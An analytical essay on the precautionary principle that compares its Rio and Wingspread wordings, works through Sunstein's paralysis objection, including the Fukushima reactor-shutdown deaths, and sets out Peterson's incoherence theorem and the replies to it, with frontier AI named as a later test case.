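# The Precautionary Principle and the Risk of Ruin: Is It Incoherent, and Does It Fit Frontier AI?

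## The precautionary principle and the dispute over it

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective measures against a serious threat before science has established that the threat is real. It is often summed up as "better safe than sorry". Governments and treaty negotiators have applied it mainly to the environment and public health, in disputes over toxic chemicals, fisheries, genetically modified crops and climate change. Much of its appeal comes from past failures. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time researchers had proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts.

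The idea entered German environmental policy in the mid-1970s under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The United Nations World Charter for Nature apparently gave it its first international recognition in 1982. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that by 2003 variations on it appeared in at least fourteen international documents. By then the European Community had also written it into its treaty as a basis for environmental policy. The variations are incompatible, and much of the argument about the principle depends on which one a speaker means.

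### Rio and Wingspread

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures.

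In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on a more demanding version during a private three-day meeting at Wingspread, a foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. Their text, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even where scientists have not fully established some of the causal links. It puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and requires decision-makers to include the people affected and examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

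| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers it | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence required | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if some causal links remain unproven |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures | Someone should take measures |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be cost-effective | None |
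| Burden of proof | No rule | On the proponent |

Principle 15 does not by itself require anyone to do anything. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their defense. For example, a minister who leaves a suspect pesticide on sale complies with the Rio wording if her reason is that every available restriction would cost farmers far more than it could save, but violates it if a cheap restriction was available and her reason is that toxicologists still disagree.

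Wingspread closes that loophole, as its participants intended. They held that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove the damage afterwards. But Turner and Hartzell observe that the text doesn't specify who must take the measures or pay for them, or how much precaution is too much. The sentence on the burden of proof is also vague. As Sunstein remarks, everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show. A manufacturer might have to show with 95% confidence that a chemical is harmless, or with 99.9999%, and far fewer chemicals would reach the market under the second standard.

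### The three parts of a precautionary rule

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every formulation of the principle specifies a harm that triggers it, a level of evidence that the activity might cause the harm, and a measure to take in response. Turner and Hartzell build on his analysis. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the three parts a tripod and treats each as adjustable. Two of his sample versions concern the same harm, one that is irreversible. The first bans any activity that might lead to such harm. The second applies only when there is some scientific evidence of the harm, and then requires only a substitute, if a feasible one exists.

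Changing one part of a precautionary rule can turn it from mild to drastic. Suppose a regulator has 100 new pesticides to review (the numbers are invented) and worries about the permanent loss of a fish species. Field studies point to that harm for 2 of the pesticides, and laboratory evidence points to it for 10, including those 2. For all 100, somebody can describe a way it might happen. If the harm and the measure, a ban, stay fixed and only the required evidence changes, the rule bans 2 pesticides when it requires field evidence, 10 when laboratory evidence is enough, and all 100 when bare possibility is enough.

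Versions of the principle can also differ in the measure they require. In a classification by the lawyer Richard Stewart, which Sunstein reproduces, two versions apply when an activity has an uncertain potential for substantial harm and its supporters cannot show that it presents no appreciable risk. One requires the best available technology, such as a better filter on a chimney, while the other prohibits the activity. There are many steps between doing nothing and prohibition, since a precaution may make the harm less likely, make it smaller, or arrange in advance for its repair.

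The Wingspread participants dropped the words "serious or irreversible", so their version of the principle covers threats of harm of any size. Under it, someone who uses a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden may need to take precautions, depending on what counts as harm to the environment.

Writers call a version of the principle weak if it says only that uncertainty is not a reason for inaction, and strong if it requires regulation even when the evidence is thin and the cost is high. Sunstein puts the Rio Declaration near the weak end and the Wingspread Statement further toward the strong end. He attacks a strong version, which he defines as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, "to avoid palpable absurdity".

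He regards weak versions as a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly one-fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem, and a weak version is enough to rebut that view. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 are harder to classify, because they allow action on inconclusive data but also ask for proportionate measures and a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.

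Defenders of a strong version of the principle cannot rescue it just by requiring more evidence before it applies. The principle is meant for cases in which the science is unsettled, and Turner and Hartzell note that a high enough evidence requirement would exclude those cases.

### A rule for acts, for proof or for evidence

So far the principle has mostly appeared as a rule for choosing whether to ban, restrict or postpone a product, given the threat and the evidence. People also use it as a rule about who must prove what, which determines what happens while proof is missing but leaves the choice of measure open. Under ordinary regulation, opponents of a product must show to some standard that it is harmful before the state will ban it. When the burden is reversed, the maker must show to some standard that the product is safe before selling it. Critics have often taken this as a demand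 for absolute proof of safety, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a misreading. Reversing the burden also gives the maker a reason to test the product, which a firm may prefer not to do if its product is presumed safe.

The third use concerns how to treat evidence. Toxicologists estimate an acceptable human dose by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight, the human limit becomes 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The factor of 100 is a margin for what animal tests cannot reveal. A regulator who reasons this way would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger, whereas scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false alarms.

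John Harris and Søren Holm object that giving extra weight to evidence on one side will distort beliefs in the long run, which may eventually do more harm than good. The usual answer is that regulators may use a different standard of evidence from scientists, because regulators want to avoid harm and scientists want the truth. That seems right as long as everyone can still tell that the regulators' figure includes a margin for caution, but it fails if the scientific literature later reports that figure as a finding.

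Steel wants the principle to do all three jobs at once. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this would count the same harm two or three times. In a hypothetical case, scientists multiply their estimate of a crop's risk by 10 to be safe. For the same reason, the regulator approves the crop only if its benefits are 10 times the estimated harm. The benefits must then be 100 times the scientists' original estimate of the harm, though nobody chose that ratio. The objection doesn't rule out using the principle for any one of the jobs alone, but anyone judging a precautionary argument should check how much caution the figures already include.

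### Cost-benefit analysis, expected value and uncertainty

Cost-benefit analysis is the rival to precaution in most of these disputes. An analyst puts a money value on all of a measure's gains and losses, usually by estimating what people would pay for the gains or accept as compensation for the losses, and recommends the option with the largest surplus. Suppose a filter for a town's water supply costs $4 million, and residents would pay a total of $6 million to avoid the illnesses it prevents. The surplus is $2 million, so the analyst would recommend buying the filter.

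That calculation assumes that the contaminant is harmful. When the harm is uncertain, the analyst uses the expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Sunstein's example, a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected loss of one death. Someone who would spend $10 million to prevent one death should, by this reasoning, spend up to $10 million to remove the risk. Sunstein thinks such a risk deserves "extremely serious attention" and a good deal of money, so his objection to the precautionary principle is not an argument for ignoring unlikely disasters.

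Expected value can also count against a precaution. If the town's contaminant has only a one in two chance of being harmful, the filter's expected benefit drops to $3 million, less than its cost. The filter is worth buying only if that chance is above two in three.

But the probability may be unknown. Economists speak of risk when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, when the outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate to it or leave it alone. One scientific opinion is that only the iron will save the lake, a second is that the lake will recover with or without the iron, and a third is that it will die either way. The death of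 the lake counts as −12, and the side effects of the iron on animals that drink the water count as −5.

If the first opinion is correct, adding iron gives −5 and doing nothing gives −12, so adding iron is better by 7. If either of the others is correct, the iron achieves nothing and adding it is worse by 5. If *p* is the probability that the first opinion is correct, adding iron has the higher expected value when 7*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42%. If nobody can put a number on *p*, this calculation can't show which option is better.

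Most real cases lie between risk and Knightian uncertainty, because experts know the odds only roughly. Sometimes that is enough to make a decision. If the lake's biologists put *p* between 50% and 80%, the authorities should add the iron. If they put it between 20% and 60%, the range straddles 42% and expected value doesn't settle the choice. In a still worse condition, which decision theorists call ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

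### The dispute

Sunstein's paralysis objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it demands, because acting and refraining both carry risk. A weak version avoids this problem but is trivial, since hardly anyone denies it. Steel calls this pair of charges, incoherence and triviality, the dilemma objection. One defense is to keep a strong rule but apply it to fewer cases. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve precaution for ruin and leave ordinary harms to cost-benefit analysis. Ruin is a loss from which the affected system cannot recover, and at the scale that matters here it usually means human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. This defense raises two questions, whether the paralysis objection still applies to the narrower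 rule and whether that rule covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, holds that frontier AI is covered. It argues that the precautionary principle, together with the human right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI, since conclusive evidence of a threat to human existence may arrive too late to act on. The article also grants that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and a critic pressing the paralysis objection would start from that concession.

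A precautionary argument has to pass several tests in order. The first two are whether the rule forbids its own remedy and whether it is logically consistent. The third is whether the threat is one of ruin, with genetically modified crops and nuclear power as test cases. The next questions are which decision rule to use when probabilities are unknown and whether tiny probabilities will dominate the decision. Frontier AI and the downsides of delaying it come last.

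## Checking whether precaution forbids its own remedy

Sunstein's paralysis objection is that a strong precautionary principle gives no direction at all, because it "bans what it simultaneously mandates" (Sunstein 2008, *Precautions & nature*). People often mistake this for the complaint that precaution makes societies timid or poor. Sunstein finds that complaint incomplete, since if too much caution would lead to a dim future, the principle should also require precautions against that future.

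The argument starts from the strong version of the principle, under which even a speculative risk calls for regulation. Regulations have side effects, and some of these are also plausible risks to health, safety or the environment. The principle therefore requires the state to prevent them, which it can do only by not regulating. But that leaves the original risk in place, which the principle also forbids. A half-measure, such as a looser limit, carries some of each risk, so the principle forbids it too.

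### How a precaution can do harm

A regulation may replace one hazard with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban asbestos, a federal court pointed out that many of the likely substitutes were known carcinogens. Sunstein's best example is arsenic in drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the American limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The next head of the EPA said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers then dug private wells in areas where the natural arsenic level could exceed 700 parts per billion.

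Regulation can also remove a benefit. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Limits on genetically modified food may prevent ecological damage, but they may also keep cheaper and more nutritious crops from people who lack money and nutritious food. Ground-level ozone damages health at low concentrations but may also reduce skin cancer and cataracts. A regulator who must act on unproven causal links would have to restrict ozone because of the first effect and leave it alone because of the second.

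The people who lose the benefit may live far from the people the rule protects. European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in nuts and cereals, were projected to prevent one death a year in a population where liver cancer killed 33,000 people a year. World Bank economists expected the same limits to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the European Union by 64%.

Even a regulation with neither of these defects costs money, and people with less money tend to die younger. Sunstein cites one estimate of a life lost for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending, and another of one for every $15 million. The arsenic rule would have cost about $200 million a year, so its cost alone might have caused between 13 and 28 deaths a year. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. Its net effect could therefore be anywhere from 99 lives saved a year (112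 − 13) to 23 lost (5 − 28).

The evidence behind these examples is uneven. The well contamination was documented, but economists dispute whether regulatory spending kills anyone, and Sunstein doesn't commit himself to either estimate. His argument doesn't require him to, because the strong principle calls for precaution even when the evidence of harm is speculative. Speculative evidence that a regulation kills is therefore enough to count against the regulation.

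A defender could reply that the principle was meant to restrain people who introduce hazards, not governments that respond to them. That would stop the argument, but it would also mean counting deaths from a faulty drug while ignoring deaths from the lack of a good one, even though the principle is supposed to protect health and the patient dies in either case.

### Wildavsky and Cross

Parts of this case are older than Sunstein's article. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies learn what is dangerous largely through trial and error, correcting mistakes as they appear. If a regulator allows no trial without a prior guarantee against error, this learning stops, and old dangers that the new technology would have reduced remain. Wildavsky also treated wealth as a source of safety because it pays for clean water, hospitals and solid buildings.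 A measure that slows growth may therefore cause deaths that nobody connects with it.

Wildavsky wanted to replace precaution with resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. Sunstein rejects this as no better than precaution, since many systems are not resilient and only the facts of the case can show which ones are. Trial and error has a similar limit. It can work for a faulty boiler, because someone will probably be left to learn from the error, but not for a harm that nobody survives.

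In a 1996 article on the "paradoxical perils" of the principle, the legal scholar Frank Cross stressed that precautionary rules can leave people less safe. Sunstein finds much of this convincing but makes a different claim. Whether a particular rule does more harm than good is an empirical question, so a defender can answer Cross by showing that the rule prevents more deaths than it causes. That answer doesn't work against Sunstein, because the strong principle condemns a remedy whenever its side effects are the kind of risk that triggers the rule, even if they are smaller than the harm the remedy prevents.

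### Why the principle still seems to guide people

If the strong principle forbids everything, it is odd that so many people believe it tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that they believe this because they look at only some of the risks, and he uses psychology to explain which ones they leave out.

People dislike losing something more than they like gaining the same thing, a tendency called loss aversion. They see a new pesticide's possible harm as a loss from the status quo, but the cheaper fruit that a ban would prevent as only a forgone gain, so the fruit gets less attention. Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. In one survey, 85% of toxicologists disagreed that natural chemicals are, as a rule, less harmful than man-made ones. Of 1,265 annual cancer deaths in England attributed to ionizing radiation, only 25 were attributed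 to human sources of radiation.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Americans remember the accident at Three Mile Island, and Sunstein thinks this partly explains why nuclear power worried them more than it worried the French, who relied on it heavily and had no such accident to remember. Strong feelings can also lead people to neglect probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said what they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. The median answer rose from $1 to $18 for a $20 penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for a painful electric shock.

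The last mechanism, and for Sunstein the largest, is that people neglect how one change affects the rest of a system. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region. Many, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters by fixing one problem at a time. They added cattle, which caused overgrazing, or drilled wells without foreseeing the effects on energy and the environment, which then endangered the food supply. In New York City, parents demanded that schools remove asbestos, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

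These findings can explain a mistake only if there is one, so they don't strengthen the proof that the principle paralyses. They also don't all count against caution. Dörner's successful participants seem to have either foreseen all the effects or taken small, reversible steps, and a preference for reversible steps is much of what defenders of precaution want. Sunstein also grants that officials neglect distant risks, that people are unrealistically optimistic, and that a precautionary principle may be a useful corrective. But he replies that environmental and health concerns are often on both sides of a dispute, and the principle gives no way to decide which side needs the corrective.

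Steel thinks history provides an answer. In *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, a review of Steel's book, Boyer-Kassem reports his argument that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems late and at great cost, while hasty and seriously harmful regulation has been relatively rare. If that is right, the side effects in Sunstein's examples are possible but usually small. That would be a good reason to lean towards precaution in general, but it can't show that a particular precaution is harmless.

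### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Over the next year or so Japan's other reactors went out of service, many for routine inspections, and the authorities kept them shut during safety reviews. Utilities burned imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, used that price rise to estimate how the shutdown affected health. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. The economists found that higher prices led people to use less electricity and increased deaths in very cold weather, when heating protects people.

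In a 2019 working-paper version, Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. The figure covers 21 large cities with about 28% of Japan's population. If everyone else had responded in the same way, the national total would be nearly 4,600, but this extrapolation is rough because people outside the big cities may heat their homes differently. Neidell and colleagues used an earlier count of 1,232 deaths from the accident for comparison, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

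That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The gap between 1,280 and 1,232 is only 48 deaths, which is too small to mean much when one of the numbers is a statistical estimate. Most of the 1,232 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, and hardly any from radiation, so the comparison is largely between one precaution and another. (Sunstein had raised the same doubt about Chernobyl, where the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people without comparing the harm of moving them with the harm of the fallout.)

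Comparing the shutdown to the 2011 accident is also misleading, because closing reactors in 2012 could only prevent deaths from later accidents. If the shutdown did cause 1,280 deaths, and another accident would kill 1,232 people as the first did, the shutdown saves lives on balance only if the reactors would otherwise have had more than one such accident in four years. That is hard to believe. If an accident would instead kill 50,000 people (an invented figure), the shutdown breaks even when the probability of one over those four years is about 2.6%. So the case for closing every reactor depended on how likely an accident much worse than Fukushima was.

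The estimate could be too low or too high. It counts deaths from cold but leaves out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel, which would add to the shutdown's toll. But the government and utilities also urged people to save electricity after the disaster, and if those appeals were stronger where prices rose most, the estimate may attribute some of their effect to prices. A subsidy for winter heating might have prevented many of the deaths even with the reactors closed. Still, the mechanism is ordinary and well understood, and the study is much better evidence that a precaution can kill than a general figure for lives lost per million dollars.

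### Steel's consistency check

One way to avoid paralysis is to rely on good judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Per Sandin's proposal that people do what a cautious person would do in the circumstances. A cautious person is unlikely to adopt a self-defeating policy. But the proposal is little help in deciding whether to close the reactors, since cautious people in Japan disagreed about that.

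Steel sets a requirement that critics can check: any combination of harm, evidence and measure must be proportional, which he defines as consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it when applied to the precaution itself. Efficiency requires that the version consistently recommend less costly precautions over more costly ones.

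The consistency check involves specifying the harm and the evidence that trigger the rule, listing the harms that the proposed measure might cause, and applying the same trigger to those harms. Advocates of a measure often fail at the last step because they accept a plausible story about how the activity could kill people but demand statistical proof that the remedy could.

Suppose a Japanese regulator adopts a version of the principle that requires measures against an activity if evidence from past cases shows it can cause 1,000 or more deaths over four years. Fukushima's 1,232 deaths are enough to trigger it. The regulator considers four measures. In the table, the 1,280 deaths come from the working paper, and the other figures are invented. Assume the evidence for each of them also comes from past cases.

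| Measure | Deaths from dearer electricity | Deaths from extra air pollution | Total over four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close every reactor and pass the cost on to households | 1,280 | 1,500 | 2,780 | Fails |
| Close every reactor and subsidize winter heating | 200 | 1,500 | 1,700 | Fails |
| Close the quarter of reactors most exposed to tsunamis | 320 | 375 | 695 | Passes |
| Keep the reactors running, raise sea walls and move backup generators uphill | 50 | 0 | 50 | Passes |

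Closing every reactor fails because it could cause 1,000 or more deaths, and the evidence for this is of the same kind as the evidence against the reactors. The heating subsidy also fails, because it addresses the cold but not the smoke. Closing a quarter of the reactors passes, and so do the sea walls. If either would reduce the danger enough, efficiency favors the cheaper one, which is probably the walls. The regulator can therefore use the rule to choose a measure and is not paralyzed.

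Sunstein anticipated repairs of this kind. He allows that the principle could be amended to remove the problem, but says it then becomes less distinctive and more like an ordinary weighing of health benefits against health harms. This is only partly true of the consistency check. The regulator in the example never asked how many lives closing a quarter of the reactors would save. The measure passed because 695 is less than 1,000, and it would have passed even if it had saved nobody. Consistency shows that a rule doesn't contradict itself in a given case, not that the measure is worth taking. Efficiency doesn't show that either, since it only ranks the precautions by cost.

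The check also works only if the list of side effects is complete. A regulator who forgot about air pollution would have counted only the 200 deaths from cold, missed the other 1,500, and passed the second measure. Dörner's participants made this kind of error.

### Which versions the objection defeats

The result of the check depends heavily on where the trigger is set. If the regulator in the example accepts bare possibility as evidence, even the sea walls fail, because somebody can describe how they might kill 1,000 people. Families might feel safe behind the walls and build houses on the shore, and then a larger wave might come over the top. Someone could invent a similar scenario for any measure. The walls also fail if the evidence standard stays the same but the harm threshold drops to 10 deaths, since they cause 50.

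So the objection defeats versions of the principle that call for action on very weak evidence or against harms of any size. The strong version that Sunstein attacks does both, and the Wingspread wording is vulnerable for the same reasons. Wingspread's requirement to examine all the alternatives may lead people to notice that the remedy is dangerous, but it doesn't tell them what to do then. The objection doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which only rules out one excuse for delay. Whether the objection defeats versions between these extremes depends on the particular remedy.

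Requiring better evidence is not enough to stop a version of the principle from forbidding its own remedy. In Japan, the evidence that expensive electricity causes deaths was about as good as the evidence that a reactor accident does, so either both would have met a stricter standard or neither would have.

Raising the harm threshold is more promising. Steel's preferred wording, as Boyer-Kassem reports it, calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe. If a catastrophe means at least 10,000 deaths, the rule allows all four of the Japanese measures, because the worst of them causes 2,780. But the Fukushima accident would no longer trigger the rule by itself, so the regulator would need a plausible mechanism for a much larger accident.

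A precautionary principle that applies only to risks of ruin doesn't forbid the measures in Sunstein's examples, because their side effects aren't ruinous. These side effects are contaminated wells, delayed drugs, lost exports and cold houses. People die of them, but a society recovers. Sunstein later proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harm.

Even with this restriction, the rule needs an evidence standard. If bare possibility were enough to trigger it, someone could argue that closing reactors makes energy scarce, that scarcity leads to war between nuclear powers, and that the war ends civilization. The rule would then forbid closing the reactors, and the paralysis would return. It would also return, on much better evidence, if the remedy for one risk of ruin carried a serious risk of ruin itself, as some people say of delaying frontier AI.

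The higher the threshold, the more harm a remedy can do without failing the check. In the example, a threshold of 10,000 deaths means the rule approves closing every reactor even though that would cause 2,780 deaths, and it would still approve if the closures caused 9,999. Someone who relies on a restricted principle avoids the paralysis objection in most cases, but still has to explain why ordinary deaths should count for so little against a chance of ruin.

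## Checking whether the rule is logically consistent

A precautionary rule can avoid forbidding its own remedies and still contradict other requirements of rational choice. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson presents two theorems meant to show that every version of the principle contradicts such requirements, and so none can reasonably govern decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. Unlike Sunstein's objection, Peterson's doesn't depend on precautions having dangerous side effects, only on their having some disadvantage.

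### Peterson's four conditions

Peterson imagines someone choosing between acts, each with several possible outcomes. This person can rank the outcomes by how good and how likely they are, but has no numerical probabilities. Some outcomes are "fatal", which in the proof means only that they fall below a cut-off point. Peterson's stronger theorem has four conditions, which *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) quotes word for word.

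The precautionary condition applies when one act is "more likely to give rise to a fatal outcome than another", and it requires the decision-maker to prefer the safer act. It holds only if the two fatal outcomes are "equally undesirable", neither is so unlikely that it can be ignored, and the riskier act is "sufficiently more likely" to cause a fatal outcome. Peterson thinks this condition is so weak that every advocate of precaution should accept it.

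If one act has "at least as good outcomes as another under all possible states of the world", dominance requires that the decision-maker not prefer the other act. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, gives the example of a sick person who has already paid for a pill that can't hurt her and can't be stored. She should take it because it may help and she has nothing to lose.

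The ranking condition, which Peterson calls total order, requires preferences to be "complete, asymmetric, and transitive". The decision-maker can compare any two acts, though she may rank them as equal. If she prefers one act to another, she does not also prefer the second to the first. And if she prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking, she also prefers the train to walking.

The Archimedean condition concerns trade-offs between fatal and nonfatal outcomes. If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, Peterson requires that some non-negligible "decrease of the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome" exactly offset the change. So a lower risk of disaster can make up for worse ordinary prospects, and better ordinary prospects can make up for some extra risk of disaster.

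### Where the contradiction arises

Suppose a government is choosing among three dam designs. The fatal outcome is that the dam bursts and floods the town below. If the dam holds, farmers get either a good or a poor harvest. The probabilities in this example are invented, and Peterson's own proof uses only rankings.

| | Dam bursts | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dam | 1% | 30% | 69% |
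| Middle dam | 2% | 60% | 38% |
| High dam | 3% | 90% | 7% |

Compared with a poor harvest, a good one is worth $100 million and a burst dam costs $3 billion. The low dam's expected value is therefore 30% of $100 million minus 1% of $3 billion, which is zero. The other two also come to zero, because each extra percentage point of burst risk adds $30 million in expected losses and $30 million in expected gains from better harvests. A cost-benefit analyst would be indifferent among the three.

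The Archimedean condition requires that some trade-off of this kind exist, but not at these particular prices. Suppose the government accepts the prices in the table. It then ranks the high dam equal to the middle dam, and the middle dam equal to the low dam. Since its ranking is transitive, it must also rank the high dam equal to the low dam.

Under the precautionary condition, the government has to decide how large a difference in risk is "sufficient", and it chooses two percentage points. The condition then doesn't apply to neighboring designs, which differ by only one point. But the high dam is two points more likely to burst than the low dam, so the condition requires the government to strictly prefer the low dam. It now ranks the low dam both above the high dam and equal to it, which is a contradiction.

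Changing the definition of "sufficient" doesn't remove the contradiction. If a difference of one point is enough, the low and middle dams already produce it. If the difference must be five points, a longer series of dams with larger benefits produces it. Peterson's 2007 restatement leaves out this proviso, so any difference in a fatal risk triggers the condition, and two acts are always enough to produce the contradiction.

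This example did not use dominance. The argument follows a proof in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) that the other three conditions conflict on their own.

Peterson concludes that one of the conditions must be dropped, and that it should be precaution, because the others are more fundamental. He keeps the principle only as a rule about what to believe. In March 2006 six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after doctors gave them a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time. Peterson argues that if the doctors had believed that a new substance is dangerous until there is sound evidence that it is safe, they might have treated one volunteer first and waited. They could still have weighed risks and benefits in the usual way, so they would have violated none of his conditions. But *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* defends a decision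 rule, and so do most people who want a ban.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its premises. One objection to their scope is that all the conditions except the one on ranking compare the outcomes of acts, so they seem to require a complete list of outcomes. Some defenders of the principle think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list. When manufacturers started using chlorofluorocarbons, for example, nobody was weighing the loss of stratospheric ozone against the benefits.

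Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, says he can answer each objection. He replies to the objection about scope that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that someone could rank the outcomes by likelihood and desirability, perhaps after learning more. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepts this for likelihood but not for desirability, because two outcomes may remain incomparable however much anyone learns.

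The scope objection is correct but doesn't help the principle much. Stefánsson points out that nobody has formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, cautious or not, for people who don't know the possible outcomes. And anyone who wants to restrict a product because it might cause a particular catastrophe has already identified that catastrophe as a possible outcome.

Another objection is that the precautionary condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem's example is a leaking nuclear plant with two repair plans. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the first plan kills the repair team in one scenario with a 10% probability, and the second kills them in five scenarios with a 4% probability each. The condition favors the second plan because 4% is less than 10%, although that plan's total probability of killing the team is 20%.

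Peterson answered that the five scenarios are better described as one, with a probability of 20%, and that the condition then gives the right result. Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson hadn't explained why that description is better, and that merging is harder when the scenarios lead to different disasters. This shows that the condition is badly formulated for acts with several fatal outcomes. But the theorem still counts against the principle, because the contradiction also arises for the dams, which have only one fatal outcome each. A general precautionary principle would presumably have to cover such simple cases too.

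The most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself says the idea behind precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if taking the risk could bring enormous benefits. The condition implies that benefits can make up for some of that risk, so Boyer-Kassem finds it unsurprising that it conflicts with precaution. He also objects to assuming that all outcomes are comparable, since it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against lives lost in another.

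Peterson granted in 2007 that trading off such different values might be impossible in practice, but he thought this didn't invalidate the ideal of rationality behind the condition. In his 2017 reply he conceded that the intuition behind the condition "is at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem took this as settling the matter, because people who adopt precaution in place of cost-benefit analysis never accepted the Archimedean condition and so aren't contradicting their own beliefs. In his view the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and whether to depart from it depends on how one values different outcomes.

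That seems right as a reading of the theorem, but many defenders of precaution can't use this defense. Steel complains that critics unfairly portray the principle as absolutist, and he accepts some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Anyone who agrees with him has to reject some other condition.

### Trade-offs without exact prices

Steel tried to reject only the word "precisely". Precaution is for cases where the information is rough, such as "some evidence" or "minimal evidence" of a catastrophe. He argued that with categories like these, any answer to exactly how much extra chance of an excellent outcome offsets a given increase in the risk of catastrophe would be arbitrary.

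Stefánsson replaces the condition with a weaker one, under which better ordinary prospects can make up for, or more than make up for, some non-negligible increase in the risk of a fatal outcome. A government that can't say which harvest exactly balances an extra point of risk may still be sure that some harvest is good enough to make up for it. If it finds the middle dam at least as good as the low one, and the high dam at least as good as the middle one, transitivity makes the high dam at least as good as the low one. The precautionary condition still makes the low dam strictly better, so Steel's objection doesn't prevent the contradiction.

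A defender might set a ceiling on catastrophic risk instead of comparing differences in risk. If one act carries a risk above the ceiling and another doesn't, the government must prefer the second. If both risks are below the ceiling, it may weigh costs and benefits. Stefánsson shows that such a rule is compatible with transitivity but can give different answers for a decision as a whole and for its parts.

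Suppose the ceiling is a 1% risk of catastrophe and the current risk is 0.1%. Two farm chemicals would each add 0.6 percentage points, and they don't interact. A regulator who considers either chemical alone gets a risk of 0.7% and can approve it for its benefits, but if she considers both together, the risk is 1.3% and she must reject the pair. To be sure of staying under the ceiling, she would have to evaluate all the chemicals anyone will ever submit as a single group. She could keep a running total instead, but then the chemical she approved would depend on which manufacturer applied first.

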